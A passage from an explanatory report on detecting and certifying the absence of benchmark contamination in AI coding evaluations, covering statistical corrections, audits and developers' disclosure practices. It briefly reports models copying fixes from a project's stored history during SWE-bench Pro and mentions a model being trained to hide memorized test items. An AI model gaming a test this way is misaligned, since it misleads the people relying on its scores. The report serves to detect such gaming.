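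Contamination and broken tests can interact. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable as written. Some tests require an exact class name that a model could only guess or remember. These tests unintentionally measure memory, so they favour contaminated models over clean ones.

Something like this may have happened on SWE-bench Pro, judging by its top score. Some of its broken tasks have weak tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Excluding those, reviewers found that 23–25% of tasks have flaws that should make a correct solution fail, so a model that hasn't seen the answers should score at most about 77%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some tasks that reviewers considered unfair, whether through memory, lucky guesses or close attention to the project's naming conventions.

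A model may also have looked up the answer during the test. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in mid-June because some models copied the fix from the project's stored history. This differs from both a broken test and contamination, since the model needn't have seen the fix in training. Epoch AI prevents such copying on SWE-bench Verified by deleting all history after the original report and blocking network access.

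Readers can't tell from a single score which of these problems affected it. Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that leaderboards should publish their leakage checks and audit results, plus a second score on any cleaner subset.

### Why a failed probe doesn't show that a task is new

In OpenAI's probe, no model recited a complete fix for a SWE-bench Pro task, but this is weak evidence that the tasks were new to the models. Pro's tasks are meant to take longer, so their fixes are presumably longer too. If a model has a 90% chance of reproducing each line of a fix, it will recite a four-line fix about 66% of the time, but a 100-line fix only about three times in 100,000. It could still have memorized enough of the long fix to have a large advantage.

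More generally, let π be the chance, before the probe, that the model trained on a task, and r the chance that the probe makes such a model recite it. If models that never saw the task never recite it, then after a failed probe

P(trained on it | no recitation) = π(1 − r) / (1 − πr)

With π = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the chance falls only from 50% to 44%. To estimate r, a tester would need a model whose training data is public, and the value might not hold for other models. The assumption about false alarms also needs checking, which a tester can do by running the same probe on tasks from after the cutoff, where most apparent recitations will be good guesses.

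For semantic duplicates, r is close to zero. For example, training on C translations of the HumanEval tasks improved Yang and colleagues' CodeLlama models. Asking the models to recite the original Python solutions would be a poor way to detect this training, because the added data didn't contain those solutions.

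## Estimating the missed duplicates and writing the certificate

Suppose a tester searches a model's training data for near-duplicates of 400 Python test tasks, and the detector flags 60 of them. Some flags are probably false, and the detector has probably missed some duplicates, so the tester also runs it on a calibration set. There, the detector finds 70 of 100 planted duplicates, a recall of 70%, and wrongly flags 4 of 200 tasks that have no duplicate, a false-alarm rate of 2%. The tester can use these figures to estimate how many of the 340 unflagged tasks have a duplicate.

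### Correcting the count

Let π be the true share of tasks with a duplicate, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. The detector flags a share r of the duplicated tasks and a share f of the others, so the total share flagged is

p = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (r − f) = (0.15 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.13 / 0.68 ≈ 0.191

or about 76.5 of the 400 tasks. The detector would correctly flag 70% of those (53.5) and wrongly flag 2% of the rest (6.5), which adds up to the 60 flags. About 23 duplicated tasks are then left among the 340 unflagged ones, or 6.7%.

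Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for results from an LLM judge and show that the uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. With the error rates above, the uncorrected rate is too high if fewer than 0.02/(0.02 + 0.30) = 6.25% of the tasks have a duplicate, and too low if more do.

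The formula can give impossible answers. If the detector had flagged only 4 of the 400 tasks, the estimate would be −1.5%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the estimate is negative whenever the flagged rate is below the false-alarm rate. In that case the search found nothing beyond its usual errors, which doesn't prove that the test has no duplicates.

Both error rates must apply to whole tasks, not to single pairs, because small errors per pair add up over 100 candidates, as the search of Olmo 3's data showed. If almost every task gets a flag, r and f are both close to 1, and the formula divides by a number close to zero.

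With only 60 flags, people can check them all by hand, which removes the false-alarm rate from the calculation. If they confirm 54, the estimate is 54/0.70 ≈ 77 duplicated tasks, again with 23 missed.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Finding 70 of 100 planted duplicates is consistent with a true recall of about 60% to 78%. At 60%, the formula gives 90 duplicated tasks, of which the detector missed 36. At 78%, it gives 68, of which the detector missed 15.

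Recall isn't the only source of error. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

Var(π) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² · r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of test tasks, m₀ the number of clean calibration tasks and m₁ the number of planted duplicates. The first term covers the choice of test tasks, the second the false-alarm rate and the third the recall. With their adjustments for small samples, the 95% interval for this example is 13% to 26%. Dividing by (r − f)² means that a weak detector makes every source of error worse. At a recall of 30%, for example, the same three errors would produce an interval more than twice as wide.

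That interval treats the 400 tasks as a sample from a larger pool. For a claim about these 400 tasks alone, the tester needs the uncertainty in the number missed, which has three parts:

- Uncertainty about recall contributes a standard error of about 5 tasks.
- Luck contributes about 6, because a detector with a recall of exactly 70% won't catch exactly 70% of any particular group.
- The false-alarm rate contributes about 1.4.

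Together these make a standard error of about 8, so a rough 95% interval for the number missed is 8 to 38.

The false-alarm rate matters much more when duplicates are rare. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) gives an example where 1.5% of people tested positive. The interval for prevalence was 1.11% to 1.97% before allowing for test errors and 0.20% to 3.50% after. Likewise, if 1.5% of a benchmark's tasks are flagged, it could have almost no duplicates, or more than twice as many as were flagged.

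Intervals are also too narrow if the tester treats related items as independent. *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often CAD programs written by five AI systems fail after someone edits their parameters. Each system wrote several programs for the same task template. When the calculation ignored the shared templates, the 95% intervals contained the true failure rate only 91.8% of the time on average, and 86.8% for one system. Accounting for them raised the average to 95.3%.

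Planted duplicates can be related in the same way. Suppose the 100 were five rewrites each of 20 solutions, and the detector's success on two rewrites of the same solution had a correlation of 0.5. They would then provide only as much information as 100/(1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33 independent duplicates, and the interval for recall would widen to about 53–83%. One remedy is to resample whole groups of rewrites. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar comments. It gets an interval by drawing whole papers at random 10,000 times, each time with new values for the judge's error rates.

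The larger risk is that recall on planted duplicates differs from recall on real ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* explicitly makes the same kind of assumption, that its judge's error rates stay constant across all 65,704 pairs. Suppose the detector finds 90% of reworded programs but only 30% of programs that use a different algorithm. If two thirds of the planted duplicates are reworded and the rest use a different algorithm, its measured recall is 70%. But if only one third of the real duplicates are reworded, its true recall is 50%, and the same 60 flags imply 108 duplicated tasks, with 54 missed. Reporting recall separately for each kind of rewrite lets readers redo the calculation with their own estimate of the mix.

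Real duplicates can also be easier to catch, because a popular task may have many copies and the detector only needs to find one. If a task has three copies and the detector misses each one independently, it would flag the task 97% of the time. The correction would then overestimate how many tasks the detector missed.

Recall can also change from one corpus or model to the next. Recall measured on Python files, for example, is weak evidence of the same detector's recall on Java files. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) argues that using one calibration set for several models needs justification.

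### Auditing the unflagged tasks

Planting more duplicates would make the recall estimate more precise, but chance would still affect which real duplicates the detector caught. A direct check is to have people search for duplicates of a random sample of the unflagged tasks.

Suppose that auditors examine 100 of the 340 unflagged tasks and find none. If a share u of these tasks has a duplicate, the chance of finding none in 100 is (1 − u)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when

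u = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%, or 10 of the 340 tasks. (A quick version of this rule is to divide 3 by the number of items checked.) Because the auditors examined a large part of a small group, an exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit of 8 tasks.

This limit covers only duplicates that the auditors were shown and could recognize. Nobody can read a whole training corpus, so auditors see a short list of candidates for each task. If the detector's search supplies that list, they won't see the duplicates that the search missed. They should use a different search method, or at least look much further down the detector's rankings.

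The tester can measure how well the audit works with the 30 planted duplicates that the detector missed. These go back into the corpus, and their tasks join the sample without the auditors' knowledge. If the auditors find 18 of the 30, the audit catches about 60% of what the detector misses. The limit then becomes 0.0295/0.60 ≈ 4.9%, or 17 tasks. (It would be higher still if the tester allowed for the uncertainty in that 60%.)

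### When the two estimates disagree

The audit seems to contradict the correction. If 23 of the 340 unflagged tasks had a duplicate and the auditors could recognize all of them, the chance of finding none in 100 tasks would be less than one in a thousand. Even the low end of the correction's interval, 8 tasks, is barely consistent with the audit's limit.

Averaging the two figures would hide the problem. There are three likely explanations, and the tester can check each of them:

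- **The audit is weak.** This is what the test with the 30 planted duplicates suggests. With the limit raised to 17 tasks, the results overlap between 8 and 17.
- **Real duplicates are easier to find than planted ones.** Comparing the confirmed duplicates with the planted ones would show whether most are simple copies.
- **Many flags are false.** If a hand check confirms only 35 of the 60 flags, the estimate falls to 50 duplicated tasks, with 15 missed.

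If none of these checks settles it, the certificate should use the higher upper limit, here 38 tasks, because a claim that tasks are new shouldn't depend on choosing the more favourable estimate.

The audit's estimate could also exceed the correction's upper limit. If the auditors confirmed duplicates of 15 of the 100 tasks, for example, about 51 of the 340 would have one. The tester should then believe the audit, because a confirmed duplicate is direct evidence, while failing to find one might only mean the search was poor. With about 54 real duplicates among the flags, recall on real duplicates would be about 51%, not 70%.

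### Comparing two detectors

Two detectors can provide an estimate without any planted duplicates. Suppose that the first finds 50 duplicated tasks, the second finds 40, and 25 are on both lists, all confirmed by hand. The first detector found 25 of the second's 40, so its recall is about 62.5%. The estimated total is therefore 50/0.625 = 80, or more generally

D = n₁ · n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the two counts and m is the number in common. The detectors found 65 different tasks between them, which leaves about 15 that both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Its 95% interval here is roughly 67 to 92.

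The formula assumes that a duplicate missed by one detector is no more likely than any other to be missed by the other detector. Suppose the 80 tasks have fairly ordinary duplicates, and another 40 have duplicates so heavily rewritten that neither detector can find them. All three counts stay the same, so the estimate is still 80, but the true total is 120.

In general, let r₁ and r₂ be the two recalls and k the covariance between finding an item with one detector and finding it with the other. The overlap is then D(r₁r₂ + k), so on average the estimate is about

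D · r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + k)

which is too low whenever k is positive. In the example, r₁ = 50/120, r₂ = 40/120 and k ≈ 0.069, which reduces 120 to 80.

Text-based detectors seem to share blind spots in this way. Spiesberger and colleagues tried five text-based decontamination methods on the same confirmed CodeForces duplicates. Three each removed about 6%, and the other two removed less than 1%. If the methods had caught duplicates independently, together they would have removed about 18%, but they removed only 10.9%. Applying the two-detector formula to a pair of these methods would probably give far too low a total.

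The detectors should therefore use different methods, such as embedding search and comparison of program outputs. Two LLM judges that read the same list of candidates are a poor choice, since both miss every duplicate the list leaves out, which makes the estimate too low. If the detectors instead specialize in different kinds of duplicate, such as Python rewrites and translations into C, their results overlap little and the estimate is too high.

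### What the certificate states

A certificate of novelty should give readers enough information to repeat the search or dispute the result. The table shows a completed certificate for the example, with invented scores.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | 400 Python tasks, version 1.0 |
| Definition of a duplicate | a training program that solves the test task, or contains a program that does |
| Data searched | all pretraining and post-training data of model M, version 3 |
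| Detector | embedding search, then an LLM judge, with versions and prompt attached |
| Search depth | the 100 closest functions to each task |
| Recall | 70 of 100 planted duplicates (95% interval 60–78%), with results for each kind of rewrite attached |
| False alarms | 4 of 200 clean tasks |
| Tasks flagged | 60 of 400 |
| Estimated remainder | about 23 of the 340 unflagged tasks (95% interval 8–38) |
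| Hand audit | no duplicates found for 100 unflagged tasks; auditors found 18 of 30 planted duplicates that the detector had missed |
| Score on all tasks | 272 of 400 (68%) |
| Score without flagged tasks | 221 of 340 (65%) |
| Control benchmark | 200 private tasks of the same kind: 63%, up 6 points from the previous model, compared with 7 points on the main test |
| Expiry | any further training of M, or any change to its data or the tests |

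The remainder also limits how far the missed duplicates could have raised the score. In the worst case, 38 of the unflagged tasks have a duplicate and the model solved all 38 from memory. In that case, it solved 183 of the other 302 tasks, or 60.6%. If the estimate of the remainder holds, the tester can claim a score of about 61% or more on tasks without a duplicate, though that figure doesn't exclude spillover.

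Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting the control benchmark, which is a partial check for spillover because spillover would mostly raise the main score. Here both scores rose by similar amounts, which is some evidence against spillover. But with 200 tasks, each control score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the comparison could easily miss a modest difference.

Expiry matters because a certificate describes only one set of training data. Further training on customers' code, for example, could add duplicates that the search never covered. Corrections also change the data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error that put ZebraLogic test puzzles into its training data, according to Spiesberger and colleagues, so a search of the old data doesn't describe the new data.

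*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* recommends similar disclosures for any result that depends on an LLM judge. Its checklist includes the correction used, a description of the calibration set, the judge's error rates and the sources of randomness that an interval covers. In this certificate, the interval for the remainder covers random variation in the calibration counts and in the search, but not any difference between planted and real duplicates.

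### What developers report now

Few published statements come close to this. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues reviewed the main models of 30 developers as of September 2024 in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024). Only nine developers gave the public enough information to judge the overlap between training and test data. Of these, four had released their training data, and five had published an analysis or described how they filtered the data. Three of the nine supplied new information only after the researchers contacted them.

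Zhang and colleagues set a low standard for passing. They accepted any reasonably specific result with a clear method and didn't assess whether the method worked. They also tried to organize a common procedure with shared tools and benchmarks. Writer, Meta and Cohere were interested, but most developers didn't adopt it, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a lack of incentives.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats contamination differently across benchmarks. ArXivMath has 49 problems from mathematics papers posted in June 2026, the month of the models' knowledge cutoff. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools, and Anthropic says it hasn't checked for overlap and that "some contamination cannot be ruled out". For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, Anthropic blocked websites that discuss the test and had another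 model search the transcripts for copied answers. These steps guard against a model looking up answers during the test, but not against it having seen them in training.

The same document reports results on BenchCAD without mentioning contamination. Fable 5.1 reached an IoU of 0.437 without tools and 0.843 with them. BenchCAD appeared in May 2026, a month before the model's knowledge cutoff, so its programs could be in the training data. But copying is unlikely to explain the difference between the two scores, because the same model produced both.

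For an earlier system card, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for memorization in the model's answers. According to the web page *Benchmark Contamination*, an automated auditor compared each of the model's SWE-bench repairs with the reference repair and rated how likely it was to be memorized. This approach doesn't require searching the training data, but like the memory probes described earlier, it can miss what a model learned from rewritten duplicates.

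For CAD, *IndustryForge-27B* gives no recall for its checks on training samples, no count of removed samples and no estimate of how many duplicates remain. The checks also cover only the roughly 52,000 samples used for extra training. The model started from Qwen3.5-VL-27B, whose training data may contain the same parts.

The *K2-Horizon* report comes closer to a certificate because it includes a log of matches, but readers would still need the scan's measured recall to estimate how many duplicates it missed.

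### Claims at different levels of access

When the training data is open, anyone can repeat the search with another detector, plant new duplicates or audit the unflagged tasks. A tester can therefore publish the full certificate, including the estimate of missed duplicates, for others to check and correct. The claim that the tasks are new still depends on whether the developer released all the training data, including data from the last stages of training.

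A developer that searches its own data privately can produce the same figures, but outsiders have to trust them. An outside group could at least test the search's recall. It would write 100 duplicates, hide them among several thousand ordinary programs and send the developer the collection without labels. The developer would add the collection to the searchable copy of its data, not to the training data, and return the matches for the outside group to score. This would show whether the detector works, but not whether the developer searched all of its data. A certificate based on a private search should name who ran each step.

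Without any access to the model's training data, a tester can't estimate how many duplicates were missed, because a search's recall on other data doesn't apply to it. The tester can still search public collections such as GitHub. If 60 of the 400 tasks have a duplicate there, the model has probably trained on some of them, but the number is unknown. For the other 340, the certificate can give their date and authorship but should list their novelty as unverified.

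Outsiders can also test the model itself. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that prompt it to continue a test item, look for words to which it assigns surprisingly high probability, or check whether it has memorized the order of the items. They warn that a developer could train a model not to reveal test items from its training data, and that some methods work only if an item occurred often enough in training.

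These methods can still expose a false claim. OpenAI reported no contamination in its CodeForces test of GPT-4. According to Zhang and colleagues, an outside user later found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems tried and none of the more recent ones. This result is a good reason to doubt the original score, but it doesn't show how many of the test problems were in the training data.
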